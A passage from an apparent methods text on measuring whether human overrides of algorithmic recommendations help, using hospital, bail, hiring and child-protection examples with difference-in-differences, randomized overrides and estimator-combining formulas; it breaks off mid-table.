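An unusual number of cases just on one side of the cutoff is one warning sign. In this example, 950 patients would fall below the cutoff and 1,050 above, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large only about 3% of the time. The analyst can also check whether age, earlier admissions or other features recorded beforehand jump at the cutoff. Neither check is conclusive. If nurses moved 50 risky patients up and 50 safe patients down, the counts would still be equal. Palomba and colleagues acknowledge that data can contradict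 the continuity assumption but can't confirm it.

### Cases far from the cutoff

Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff provides evidence only about cases near it. In the mid-Atlantic court, about 1,700 of the 37,855 cases had exactly 18 points, the highest score at which the algorithm recommended release. Judges who decide well which defendants to release among those with 18 or 19 points may decide badly among those with 25, whose scores favor detention more strongly and whose files may contain different kinds of information.

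The evidence is therefore most useful for deciding whether to move the cutoff a little, and much less useful for deciding whether to ban overrides, because a ban affects every score. An organisation that has used different cutoffs at different times or places can estimate the effect at each one and see how quickly it changes with the score. Even then, a large move could change how reviewers behave. For example, doctors who review twice as many patients have less time for each, but the estimate at the old cutoff comes from doctors with the old workload.

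## Before-and-after comparisons when an algorithm is introduced

Organisations usually start using an algorithm on a known date, and large ones often introduce it at different sites on different dates. Comparing results before and after the start date covers cases at every score, not just those near a cutoff. But before the algorithm was introduced, people had no recommendations to override, so the comparison shows how people do with and without the algorithm. Estimating the value of their overrides requires further data.

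### Interrupted time series and difference-in-differences

Suppose the hospital introduced its algorithm at the start of year 4 and a neighbouring hospital never did. The table gives each hospital's loss per 10,000 patients, measured in relapses, with 20 admissions counting as one relapse. The 299 comes from the log, which records 184 relapses and 2,300 admissions (equivalent to 115 relapses).

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
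|---|---|---|---|---|
| This hospital (algorithm from year 4) | 360 | 350 | 340 | 299 |
| Neighbouring hospital (no algorithm) | 340 | 330 | 320 | 305 |

An interrupted time series uses only the hospital's own history. The analyst fits

$$L_t = \alpha + \beta t + \tau\,\text{Post}_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $L_t$ is the loss in year $t$ and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 once the algorithm is in use. The loss had been falling by 10 a year, so the trend predicts 330 for year 4, and the estimated effect $\tau$ is −31. If a mild flu season also reduced relapses in year 4, this method gives the algorithm the credit.

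Difference-in-differences uses the neighbour to estimate what would have changed anyway. The hospital's loss fell by 41 and the neighbour's by 15, so the estimate is −26. To see what this assumes, let $U_{g,t}$ be the loss at hospital $g$ in year $t$ if doctors decide unaided, and $W_{g,t}$ the loss if they have the algorithm. With $g=1$ for this hospital and $g=0$ for the neighbour,

$$(W_{1,4} - U_{1,3}) - (U_{0,4} - U_{0,3}) = (W_{1,4} - U_{1,4}) + \big[(U_{1,4} - U_{1,3}) - (U_{0,4} - U_{0,3})\big].$$

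The effect of the algorithm is $W_{1,4} - U_{1,4}$. The square bracket is zero under the parallel-trends assumption that, without the algorithm, the hospital's loss would have changed by as much as the neighbour's. The two hospitals can have different losses, as they do here, as long as the gap would have stayed the same. The analyst doesn't need unconfoundedness, because each year's loss comes from the decisions doctors actually made for all their patients.

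The hospitals' results changed similarly from year 1 to year 3, which gives some support to the assumption that they would have done so in year 4 without the algorithm. Analysts usually check this with an event study, which estimates the gap between the groups in each period before and after the introduction. But no earlier data can confirm what would have happened in year 4. The assumption would fail if the hospital that adopted the algorithm bought it in response to an unusually bad year, since its results would probably have recovered anyway, or if it hired more nurses at the same time.

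### Staggered introductions

With many sites and starting dates, the standard approach is a regression such as

$$Y_{lt} = \delta_l + \gamma_t + \alpha T_{lt} + \varepsilon_{lt},$$

where $\delta_l$ is the usual level at site $l$, $\gamma_t$ captures changes common to all sites at time $t$, and $T_{lt}$ is 1 once the site uses the algorithm. The estimate of $\alpha$ can be badly wrong even if parallel trends hold. Suppose the algorithm reduces a site's loss by 10 in its first year and by 30 in its second, as staff learn to use it, and nothing else changes.

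| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East (algorithm from year 2) | 300 | 290 | 270 |
| West (algorithm from year 3) | 300 | 300 | 290 |

For these six numbers, the regression estimates an effect of exactly zero because it averages two comparisons, −10 and +10. Between years 1 and 2, East improves by 10 and West doesn't change, which gives the correct estimate of −10. Between years 2 and 3, West introduces the algorithm and improves by 10, but East improves by another 20. The regression uses East as the control group, so West appears to have done 10 worse than it should have, which gives the +10.

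The analyst can avoid this by comparing each site only with sites that don't yet have the algorithm. That gives the right answer for East in year 2 but no answer for year 3, when every site has the algorithm. To measure the longer-run effect, an organisation has to keep some sites without it for longer.

### Why the effect of the algorithm isn't override value

Before-and-after designs estimate $V_{\text{unaided}}$, the comparison with people deciding unaided. Estimating the value of overrides relative to the algorithm's recommendation also requires the loss from the algorithm alone. The four hospitals in this table have the same loss when doctors use the algorithm but differ in the other two loss columns.

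| | Doctors unaided | Doctors with algorithm | Algorithm alone | Gain from introducing it | Override value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 325 | 299 | 276 | 26 | −23 |
| Hospital B | 325 | 299 | 330 | 26 | 31 |
| Hospital C | 290 | 299 | 276 | −9 | −23 |
| Hospital D | 290 | 299 | 330 | −9 | 31 |

Hospital A is the one in the log, with $m = 32$. Introducing the algorithm helped there even though the overrides did harm. At Hospital D the algorithm made decisions worse, but would have done more damage if doctors hadn't overridden it. A before-and-after study can't distinguish A from B, or C from D. The two quantities are linked by

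$$V_{\text{rec}} = V_{\text{unaided}} - (L_{H^0} - L_A),$$

where $L_{H^0}$ is the loss from unaided doctors and $L_A$ the loss from the algorithm alone. For Hospital A, this is 26 − 49 = −23.

Records from before the algorithm was introduced don't show what would have happened if staff had followed the advice they overrode. A doctor who now admits a patient against advice to discharge would probably have admitted the same patient before there was any advice, so neither period records how that patient would have done at home. To observe such outcomes, the hospital would need a site or a period in which staff carried out every recommendation. A staggered introduction could provide one if some sites moved from unaided decisions to advice and then to binding recommendations.

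The problem is easier if the question concerns decisions rather than their outcomes, because the analyst can run the algorithm on past cases and count what it would have decided. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, measured differences between social groups in investigation rates for workers with and without an algorithm, and calculated them for the algorithm alone. The differences were smallest for workers with the algorithm. These workers also seemed to reduce health disparities more than the algorithm alone would have, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

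*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students in trials of algorithmic tools to help separate the advisers' contribution from the tool's.

### Job tests at 15 firms

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined what happened when firms introduced an algorithm and when managers overrode it. The figures here are from their 2017 revision. Fifteen firms introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Of the 127 locations in the sample, 97 adopted the test during the study, at different times. An algorithm graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. The researchers mainly measured how long new workers stayed. Half of the completed jobs lasted no more than 99 days, and the firms paid for training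 that took up much of that time.

Testing lengthened job tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25%. Among completed jobs only, the increase was about 14%. The estimate fell from 0.37 to 0.24 log points when the researchers allowed for changes at each firm in each year, so part of the raw improvement probably came from other things the firms were doing. The effect also seemed to grow over time, which can distort the standard regression they used. The 30 locations that hadn't adopted the test provide some valid comparisons, and any remaining bias is more likely to make the estimate too low than too high.

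The test was therefore useful, but managers might still have improved on it. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception whenever a manager hires an applicant while rejecting someone with a better colour. In the terms used for the hospital, each exception combines a permissive override for the person hired with a restrictive one for the person rejected. With $N^h$ for applicants hired, $N^n$ for applicants not hired, and subscripts for colours, the exception rate is

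$$\frac{N^h_y N^n_g + N^h_r\,(N^n_g + N^n_y)}{\text{largest possible number of exceptions}}.$$

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She passed over four greens for the yellow applicant, which counts as four exceptions. The maximum possible was 16, if she had hired both reds, so her exception rate is 25%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

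Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter tenure. Hires by managers at the 10th percentile of exception rates stayed about 15% longer than hires by managers at the 90th. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test.

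If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have had better results. The opposite pattern, in which they had worse results, suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistakes. It doesn't show that a typical exception was harmful, because a manager's first few could be good and the rest bad. In that case, a limit on exceptions would be more justified than a ban.

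Some managers might have faced weaker applicants. If the green applicants in one month are poor, or turn down their offers, a good manager will hire more yellows, and her hires may leave sooner through no fault of hers. The data don't include offers. Hoffman and colleagues reply that they averaged each manager's rate over many groups of applicants, typically 18, which removes much of the bad luck and noise. They also found similar results in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where managers were less likely to run out of greens.

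Their most direct check compares applicants whom a manager passed over one month and hired later with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, though chance could explain the difference. Greens and yellows passed over for a red stayed 14% and 12% longer than the red. This is good evidence against the weak-applicant explanation, especially for exceptions involving reds. But it covers only people the firm eventually hired. Managers may have been right about the applicants they never hired, whose tenure nobody can observe.

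Managers might also have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for better workers. The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of hires and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. They caution that discretion may be more valuable in skilled jobs and that restricting it could demoralize managers.

### Recommendations added to existing scores

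When an algorithm is introduced, people usually start seeing its predictions and recommendations at the same time. In Kentucky, judges already saw whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended against money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to separate the effect of recommendations from the effect of predictions.

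Her difference-in-differences analysis compared low-risk and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, before and after the law. The share of lenient decisions, those without money bail, rose by 50%. She also compared defendants just below the high-risk cutoff with those just above it. Because other things changed at that cutoff too, she subtracted the jump in decisions before the law from the jump after it, a method called difference-in-discontinuities. She estimated that the lenient share rose by about 40% for cases near the cutoff.

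The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored until then. Albright checked whether decisions jumped between low and moderate risk before the law, and estimated that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself is 30–40% for marginal cases. Judges could also have read the lack of a recommendation for high-risk defendants as advice to be harsh. That seems unlikely, since McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that decisions just above the cutoff didn't change.

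McKay reports that in the months before the law, judges let 32% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants go without money bail. A 50% increase brings that to about 48%, so judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law advised against it. Before the law, the same decisions would not have counted as overrides, because there was no recommendation to override. A rise in the number of overrides after such a change is therefore weak evidence of how judges' own views have changed.

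### Use that fades over time

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, followed the same Kentucky law for longer in a 2018 study. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points at first, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. She described the judges as returning to their earlier habits. But Kentucky stopped using the 2011 version of the algorithm in July 2013, so the switch to a new version may account for some of the decline.

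The overall release rate changed less, presumably because some defendants would have paid bail anyway. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that releases of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation, but they rose by 4. The calculation uses only decisions, so it measures how much the judges' overrides limited the reform but not whether those overrides prevented any misconduct.

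Virginia began using risk scores in felony sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants eligible for a score with ineligible ones, in the two years before the change and the two years after. They found no net effect on nonviolent offenders' chance of incarceration or sentence length, and no robust fall in their reoffending.

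Judges gave shorter sentences to offenders with low scores and longer ones to those with high scores, and these changes cancelled out, leaving a net effect of zero. Offenders just inside the low-risk category were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just outside it. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert someone from incarceration, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

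Many of these overrides were probably deliberate. Virginia's algorithm gives heavy weight to youth because it predicts reoffending, while judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised the incarceration rate of offenders under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had followed every recommendation. An analyst who valued the overrides by reoffending alone would count this leniency as a mistake. The final version of their paper, published in 2024, also concludes that judges' departures from the recommendations suggest they had aims besides reducing reoffending.

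Virginia's data had no risk scores for people sentenced before the algorithm was introduced. The researchers had to approximate them from age, offence and criminal history to see how sentences had changed at different levels of risk. An organisation can calculate these scores exactly if it saves the algorithm's inputs for decisions made before its introduction.

### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

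This was possible for Allegheny County's child protection hotline. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) uses scores from a later version of the county's screening tool for reports going back to 2013, three years before the tool existed. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they helped build the tool, though the county didn't commission the study.

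The tool applied to all families, with no group left for comparison, so the researchers compared how investigation rates changed for reports involving Black and white children. Before the tool's introduction, workers investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The gap then narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1, or 48%. The parallel-trends assumption here is that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The opioid crisis, which mainly affected white families, could have changed the gap, so the researchers adjusted for drug and alcohol concerns.

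For removals of children from home, they could relax that assumption. The tool shouldn't affect how workers handle allegations of abuse, because they must always investigate them. A triple difference takes the change in the racial gap among reports that workers could screen out and subtracts the change among those they had to investigate. This cancels any trend that affects both kinds of report equally. By this measure, the gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, or 48%, but the result is significant only at the 10% level.

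The evidence that the gap in investigations narrowed is stronger, but the narrowing may not have lasted. In yearly estimates, the gap fell when the tool arrived and then widened again. The reduction lasted among reports with the highest scores. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to screen out most of those reports, which may have kept them from drifting back to their earlier behavior.

These results compare workers who had the tool with workers who didn't, so they don't show whether overrides widened or narrowed the gap. With scores for every report, the researchers could calculate what the gap in investigations would have been if workers had followed a fixed cutoff, as *Better Together?* did. It is harder to establish whether the overrides protected children, because the agency learns less about families it doesn't investigate.

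### Overrides and the election calendar

Override behavior can also change when the algorithm stays the same. Angelova and colleagues found that just before an election, bail judges became more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendations to detain. They used difference-in-differences to compare 17 judges who were up for re-election in 2017 with 38 who weren't, over 38,953 bail hearings. The two groups received similar cases, and both overrode about 23% of recommendations over the whole period.

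Misconduct hardly changed before the election, but the study was probably too small to show whether the extra detentions prevented any. The algorithm recommended detention for a fifth of defendants. If judges released 10 percentage points fewer of them, they would detain an extra 2% of all defendants. If 30% of those would have committed misconduct, the overall misconduct rate would fall by only 0.6 points. The judges up for re-election heard about 865 cases a quarter, so chance alone would typically move their quarterly rate by about a point.

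A log from the months before an election would contain fewer permissive overrides than usual, and probably a different selection. The judges' average override value over several years could then be a poor estimate for any one quarter. An analyst can estimate the value separately for periods when reviewers are under unusual pressure, but each period will contain fewer overrides, so the estimates will be noisier.

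## Adding a small amount of randomization

An organisation that randomizes a few decisions can observe outcomes that its ordinary log would never contain. The outcomes it observes depend on what it randomizes.

| What chance decides | What the organisation learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the reviewer sees the recommendation | The value of showing it, $V_{\text{unaided}}$ | How the algorithm would do alone |
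| Whether a recorded override takes effect | The value of the overrides in the draw, $V_{\text{rec}}$ | How reviewers would decide unaided |
| Which reviewer gets the case | Differences in results between reviewers | How the algorithm would do alone, without extrapolation |
| How staff treat a case near a cutoff | The effect of the step that the cutoff triggers, for borderline cases | The effect far from the cutoff |

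Only the second design directly estimates $m$, the number the hospital is missing. When a doctor records that she wants to admit a patient against the recommendation, a computer randomly selects 5% of such cases, and those patients are sent home instead. Their relapse rate estimates what the rate would be if all 800 were sent home, whatever the doctors knew about them. The hospital doesn't need to randomize permissive overrides, because it already sees how those 500 patients fare.

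This design is also the hardest to defend ethically. A court could hardly release people at random after a judge had ordered their detention, and a hospital would probably let doctors exempt patients they thought were in danger. The result would then cover only the remaining patients. If doctors exempted 100 of the 800, including 20 of the 32 who would relapse, the estimated relapse rate would be 1.7% instead of 4%.

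Assigning cases to reviewers at random makes comparisons between lenient and strict reviewers more reliable, because the analyst no longer has to assume that the rota assigns cases as if at random. But the analyst still has to extrapolate to a reviewer who never overrides the algorithm.

In the fourth design, called a tie-breaker, the hospital could discharge everyone below 35 points automatically, have doctors review everyone above 45, and toss a coin for those in between. Comparing the two groups in the middle band gives the average effect of review there, without assuming that risk follows a straight line or that nurses never nudge a score past the cutoff. Art Owen and Hal Varian showed in 2020 that, with a straight line on each side, precision keeps improving as the band widens. If scores are evenly spread, a sharp cutoff needs four times as many cases as full randomization for the same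 precision, while tossing a coin for the middle half needs about 1.7 times as many. The drawback is that more patients get a decision by chance when their score favours one option.

### Recording the decision before the draw

The doctor has to commit to a decision before anyone knows the result of the draw. If the computer first tells her that a patient will go home whatever she decides, she has little reason to record an override and may do so only when she feels strongly. The overridden patients sent home by the draw would then be riskier than the other overridden patients, which would bias the comparison between the two groups. The log should keep her decision, the recommendation, the result of the draw and what staff did.

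The hospital also needs to log the probability used in each draw. Suppose it carries out the recommendation for 2% of overridden low-score patients and 10% of middle-score ones. It then sends home 6 low-score and 50 middle-score patients, and we would expect about 0.06 and 2.9 of them to relapse if the rates are 1% and 5.8%. The raw relapse rate is 5.3%, which is too high because riskier patients were more likely to be drawn. Dividing by the logged probabilities gives $0.06/0.02 + 2.9/0.10 = 32$ relapses among the 800 overridden patients, or 4%. This is the same inverse propensity weighting as before, but the hospital set these propensities itself and doesn't have to estimate them.

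Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) make a similar proposal for websites and chatbots in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*. They suggest logging one item that the system could have shown but didn't, along with its probability relative to that of the item shown. An analyst can then estimate effects even if unrecorded user traits influenced which items the system considered. For an override, the two items are the doctor's decision and the recommendation. Athey and colleagues note that technology firms don't routinely log probabilities because calculating them takes a lot of computation when the catalogue is large, but this isn't a problem for a hospital choosing between two options.

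### What randomizing the recommendation identifies

Most trials randomize whether reviewers see the recommendation, because this leaves every decision to a person. Both groups in such a trial have the selective labels problem, but Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still use it to measure whether advice reduces errors.

Let $Z=1$ if the reviewer sees the recommendation, and let $H(1)$ and $H(0)$ be the decisions with and without it. As before, $Y^*$ is the outcome without intervention. Each case belongs to one of four types, with shares

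$$p_{yh}(z) = P(Y^*=y,\ H(z)=h).$$

Here $p_{10}$ is the share of missed risks, where the reviewer didn't intervene and the event followed, and $p_{01}$ is the share of needless interventions. If a needless intervention does $r$ times as much harm as a missed risk, the expected loss is

$$L(z) = p_{10}(z) + r\,p_{01}(z).$$

The trial reveals $p_{10}$, but not $p_{01}$, because nobody sees what would have happened to people without the intervention they received. However, randomization gives both groups the same expected share of safe cases, and every safe case either gets an intervention or doesn't:

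$$p_{00}(1) + p_{01}(1) = P(Y^*=0) = p_{00}(0) + p_{01}(0).$$

Subtracting one side from the other removes the unknown share of safe cases and leaves

$$p_{01}(1) - p_{01}(0) = p_{00}(0) - p_{00}(1).$$

Any fall in needless interventions therefore appears as an equal rise in safe people left alone, which the trial does record. The difference in loss contains only observed quantities:

$$L(1) - L(0) = \big[p_{10}(1) - p_{10}(0)\big] - r\,\big[p_{00}(1) - p_{00}(0)\big].$$

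Suppose the hospital hides the recommendation for a random half of its patients.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Discharged and relapsed | 100 | 92 |
| Discharged and stayed well | 3,650 | 3,758 |
| Admitted | 1,250 | 1,150 |

With the recommendation, doctors made 108 fewer needless admissions, though the hospital doesn't know the total in either group. There were also 8 fewer relapses, but the standard error of that difference is about 14, so it could easily be due to chance.

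The derivation requires that the recommendation affect outcomes only through the decision. It would fail if a defendant behaved differently because a judge told him his risk score. The derivation also requires that the assignment in one case not affect decisions in other cases.

The trial has no group in which the algorithm decides alone, so the analyst can only bound its results. With $A=0$ for a recommendation not to intervene, the algorithm's share of missed risks must lie between

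$$\max_z P(Y=1, H=0, A=0 \mid Z=z) \quad \text{and} \quad P(A=0) - \max_z P(Y=0, H=0, A=0 \mid Z=z).$$

The lower limit counts only the events that reviewers saw, and the upper limit assumes that everyone whose outcome is missing would have had an event. Taking the larger figure from the two groups helps when reviewers in one group did not intervene with some people who were similar to those who got an intervention in the other. With a single group, the gap between the limits is the share of restrictive overrides, as in the hospital's worst-case bounds. Calculating the limits separately for people with different features can narrow the gap further.

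### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which tested the same risk assessment as the Utah trial. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe the trial's design in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A court employee numbered cases as they came in, and staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the number was even. The judge had a police affidavit in every case, and lawyers sometimes added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, all decided by one judge, and uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases.

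Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The judge set cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the recommendation, so the advice changed which defendants were assigned cash bail more than it changed how many were.

The published counts illustrate the derivation. Without the printout, the judge released 705 of 943 defendants without cash bail, and 211 of those released committed a new offence. With the printout, the judge released 705 of 948, and 202 of them committed a new offence. Missed risks fell from 22.4% to 21.3% of cases, and safe releases rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so needless bail fell by 0.7 points. The total error rate therefore fell by about 1.7 points, but the standard error is nearly 4 points, so this is not evidence of a real change. Using slightly updated data and adjusting for defendants' features,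 Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new offences or violent offences.

The algorithm alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge. Its share of wrong decisions was significantly higher for violent offences, but the comparison for new offences of any kind was inconclusive. The disagreements between the judge and the algorithm help to explain these results. In 20.7% of all cases, the judge, without seeing the recommendation, released a defendant for whom the algorithm would have recommended bail. In another 9.4%, the judge set bail for a defendant whom the algorithm would have released. If the first group offended as often as everyone the judge released unaided, about 5% of them would have committed a violent offence, so bail would have been needless for nearly all of them. Even if the judge was wrong about every one of the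 9.4%, the algorithm's error rate would be about 9 percentage points higher. For new offences of any kind, at a rate of 30%, the same calculation gives a range from 1 point lower to 18 points higher, depending on how many of the 9.4% the judge got wrong.

The comparison also depends on the relative harm of the two errors. For violent offences, the unaided judge did significantly better than the algorithm if needless bail does at least 0.35 times as much harm as a missed offence. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. The algorithm alone was not significantly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

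### Dane County and the mid-Atlantic court

In the mid-Atlantic bail study, by contrast, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm at their own release rates. Much of this difference probably arises because the Dane County analysis used the tool's own cutoff, which recommended bail in 36% of cases, whereas the judge set it in 25%. A tool that ranks defendants well can still recommend bail needlessly in many cases if its cutoff is harsh. If Dane County raised the cutoff to match the judge's rate, the judge's advantage might shrink or disappear.

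The tools also differ, as the mid-Atlantic city used its own points system, which had a more detailed score than Dane County's. The Dane County result concerns only one judge, who could resemble the tenth of mid-Atlantic judges estimated to do better than their algorithm. Unlike the mid-Atlantic estimates, the Dane County bounds don't require extrapolation across judges, but they may not apply to other judges.

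### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* involved many more reviewers and tested the effect of access to an algorithm. In one Colorado county, teams of social workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, a random draw determined whether a team could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting each child's removal from home. The study covers 4,681 children. Families reported again kept their assignment, so teams did not gradually gain access to scores for most of the comparison group. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

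The researchers linked these records to hospital visits across the state, so they had outcomes for children whether or not anyone investigated. Access to the tool lowered an index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.068). Teams investigated about as many families as before, and didn't investigate high-scoring families more often. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores, perhaps because the tool summarized a family's history and left more time to discuss the new allegation.

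This is good evidence that the tool was useful, but it doesn't measure the value of overrides. The tool showed a score without recommending a decision, so the analyst has to decide what counts as an override. If a score of 20 counts as advice to investigate, then not investigating a child with that score is an override. Among those children, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it. This suggests workers with the tool were better at choosing which high-scoring families to leave alone (p = 0.07). It doesn't show whether investigating those families would have been better still.

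The trial had no group in which investigations were decided by score alone, because the law requires some investigations regardless of score. The researchers instead estimated what would have happened if the 30% of children with the highest scores had been investigated. They assumed that children outside this group whom workers had investigated would have done no worse without an investigation. For children in the group whom workers had not investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation, the same for every child. These assumptions favour the algorithm, but workers with the tool still did slightly better when the assumed benefit was realistic, although the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper's conclusion that workers with the tool would outperform automation is therefore plausible, but stronger than the results on child harm support.

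### Forty patients

Randomizing whether overrides take effect would answer the question directly, but a small draw gives a very imprecise answer. Carrying out the discharge recommendation for 5% of the 800 overridden patients gives 40 patients. If their true relapse rate is 4%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{40}} = 0.031,$$

or about 3 percentage points. The hospital should expect one or two relapses, and there is a 20% chance of none. Scaled up to 800 patients, the standard error on $m$ is about 25 relapses, which is nearly as large as the estimate of 32.

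The overrides become worth their extra beds at about 57 relapses, a rate of 7.1%. To distinguish that rate reliably from 4%, the hospital would need roughly 400 randomized overrides, or ten years of draws at this pace. It would need more than 3,000 to distinguish 4% from 5%, the rate at which the doctors' relapse total equals the algorithm's. Forty cases are too few to do either alone, but the hospital can make better use of them by combining them with the rest of its log.

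### Choosing the probabilities

The hospital can also improve precision by choosing carefully whom to include in the draw. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) studies this problem for services that recommend music or videos. It looks for the recommendation probabilities that minimize the error when an analyst later uses inverse propensity weighting to evaluate a target policy.

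If the organisation knows nothing about the target policy or the results of each action, giving every action an equal chance protects best against the worst case. If it knows both, the best probability for action $a$ in circumstances $x$ is

$$\pi_{\text{log}}(a \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid x)\sqrt{\mu(a,x)},$$

where $\mu$ is the chance of the recorded event. The formula concentrates on actions that the target policy would take and that often produce the event, because those contribute most to the variance. An organisation with several candidate policies should spread its draws to cover them all. If it has only rough predictions of $\mu$, it should pull them towards their average first, since treating noisy predictions as exact makes the final estimate less precise.

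In one of the paper's simulations, with 10,000 possible items, 1,000 observations from a well-chosen policy were as informative as 100,000 from equal probabilities. A hospital choosing between two options would gain much less. Under the square-root rule, its 40 draws would include 8 low-score and 32 middle-score patients instead of 15 and 25, which lowers the standard error on $m$ only from about 24.6 to 23.2.

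The rule also has a drawback in hospitals that it doesn't have in music. Douglas and colleagues consider events that the firm wants, such as a user playing a song, so making them more common during data collection is a benefit. In the hospital, the event is a relapse, and under the more precise design the hospital sends home more of the patients likely to have one. The expected number of relapses in the draw rises from 1.6 to 1.9, and a hospital might reasonably decide that the added precision doesn't justify the increase.

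### Reviewers who know about the draw

People may behave differently when they know that chance decides some cases. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that a judge who sees a risk score in only half of her cases may largely ignore it to keep her decisions consistent. The trial would then underestimate the effect of showing the score in every case.

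In the simplest model, the chance that a judge follows a recommendation she disagrees with is $b + as$, where $s$ is the share of her cases that come with a recommendation. Suppose $b$ is 20%, $a$ is 40%, and following every recommendation would raise her bail rate by 10 percentage points. Showing her recommendations in half of her cases would raise the bail rate in those cases by 4 points, while showing them in all of her cases would raise it by 6.

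Other reactions could bias the result in the opposite direction. A judge who tires of warnings may respond less as she sees more of them, so a half-scale trial would overestimate the effect of full use. She may also lose trust after seeing the algorithm make mistakes. Either way, her decision about one defendant depends on what she saw in earlier cases, which violates the assumption that cases don't affect each other.

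Raji and Liu simulated these reactions using the Dane County data and found that they could change the estimated effects considerably. The simulations assume that judges react in these ways, so they show how much the reactions could change the estimates, not that the reactions occurred. Imai and colleagues had tested for effects between cases in Dane County and found no significant ones. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffled the order of cases but kept the overall share of cases with a recommendation at one half, so it couldn't detect a reaction to that share.

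One remedy is to randomize reviewers as well as cases, so that some always see the recommendation and others never do. This matches full use more closely, but the sample consists of a few dozen reviewers instead of thousands of cases, and differences in their leniency add noise. This design is impossible with only one judge, as in Dane County.

A draw on overrides raises similar problems. A doctor who knows that the draw may reverse her decision could override less carefully, or find another way to get a patient a bed. She might also arrange extra follow-up for patients sent home by the draw, which would make discharge look safer than it usually is. The hospital could randomly assign wards different probabilities of reversing an override, such as 0%, 2% and 10%, and compare how often doctors override. A clear difference would show that doctors were reacting to the draw. Similar rates would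 be reassuring but not conclusive, because doctors could override equally often while choosing different patients.

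## Combining a small randomized sample with a large log

A hospital that randomizes a few overrides gets an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Its log gives a much more precise estimate, which may be biased because doctors knew things the log omits. Most methods for combining the two gain precision by accepting some risk of bias.

Suppose doctors admit 3,200 patients against the recommendation over four years, and a random draw sends 250 of them home. The true relapse rate for such patients at home is 6%, but the log estimate is still 4% because doctors notice warning signs that aren't recorded. At 6%, the doctors' overrides prevent a net eight relapses a year, and at 4% they cause a net eight. The randomized estimate is unbiased with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, while the log estimate has a standard error of only 0.2 points but is 2 points too low on average.

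### How much weight to give the log

Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the log estimate and $1-\lambda$ the weight on the randomized one. If the two are independent and the log's bias is $b$, the mean squared error of the weighted average is

$$\text{MSE}(\lambda) = \lambda^2(b^2 + \sigma_{\text{log}}^2) + (1-\lambda)^2\sigma_{\text{rand}}^2.$$

Precision weighting ignores $b$ and weights each estimate by one over its variance. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, give the weight that minimizes the error when the bias isn't zero. For independent estimates it is

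$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_{\text{rand}}^2}{b^2 + \sigma_{\text{rand}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{log}}^2}.$$

| Estimate | Weight on the log | Bias (points) | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized sample alone | 0% | 0 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
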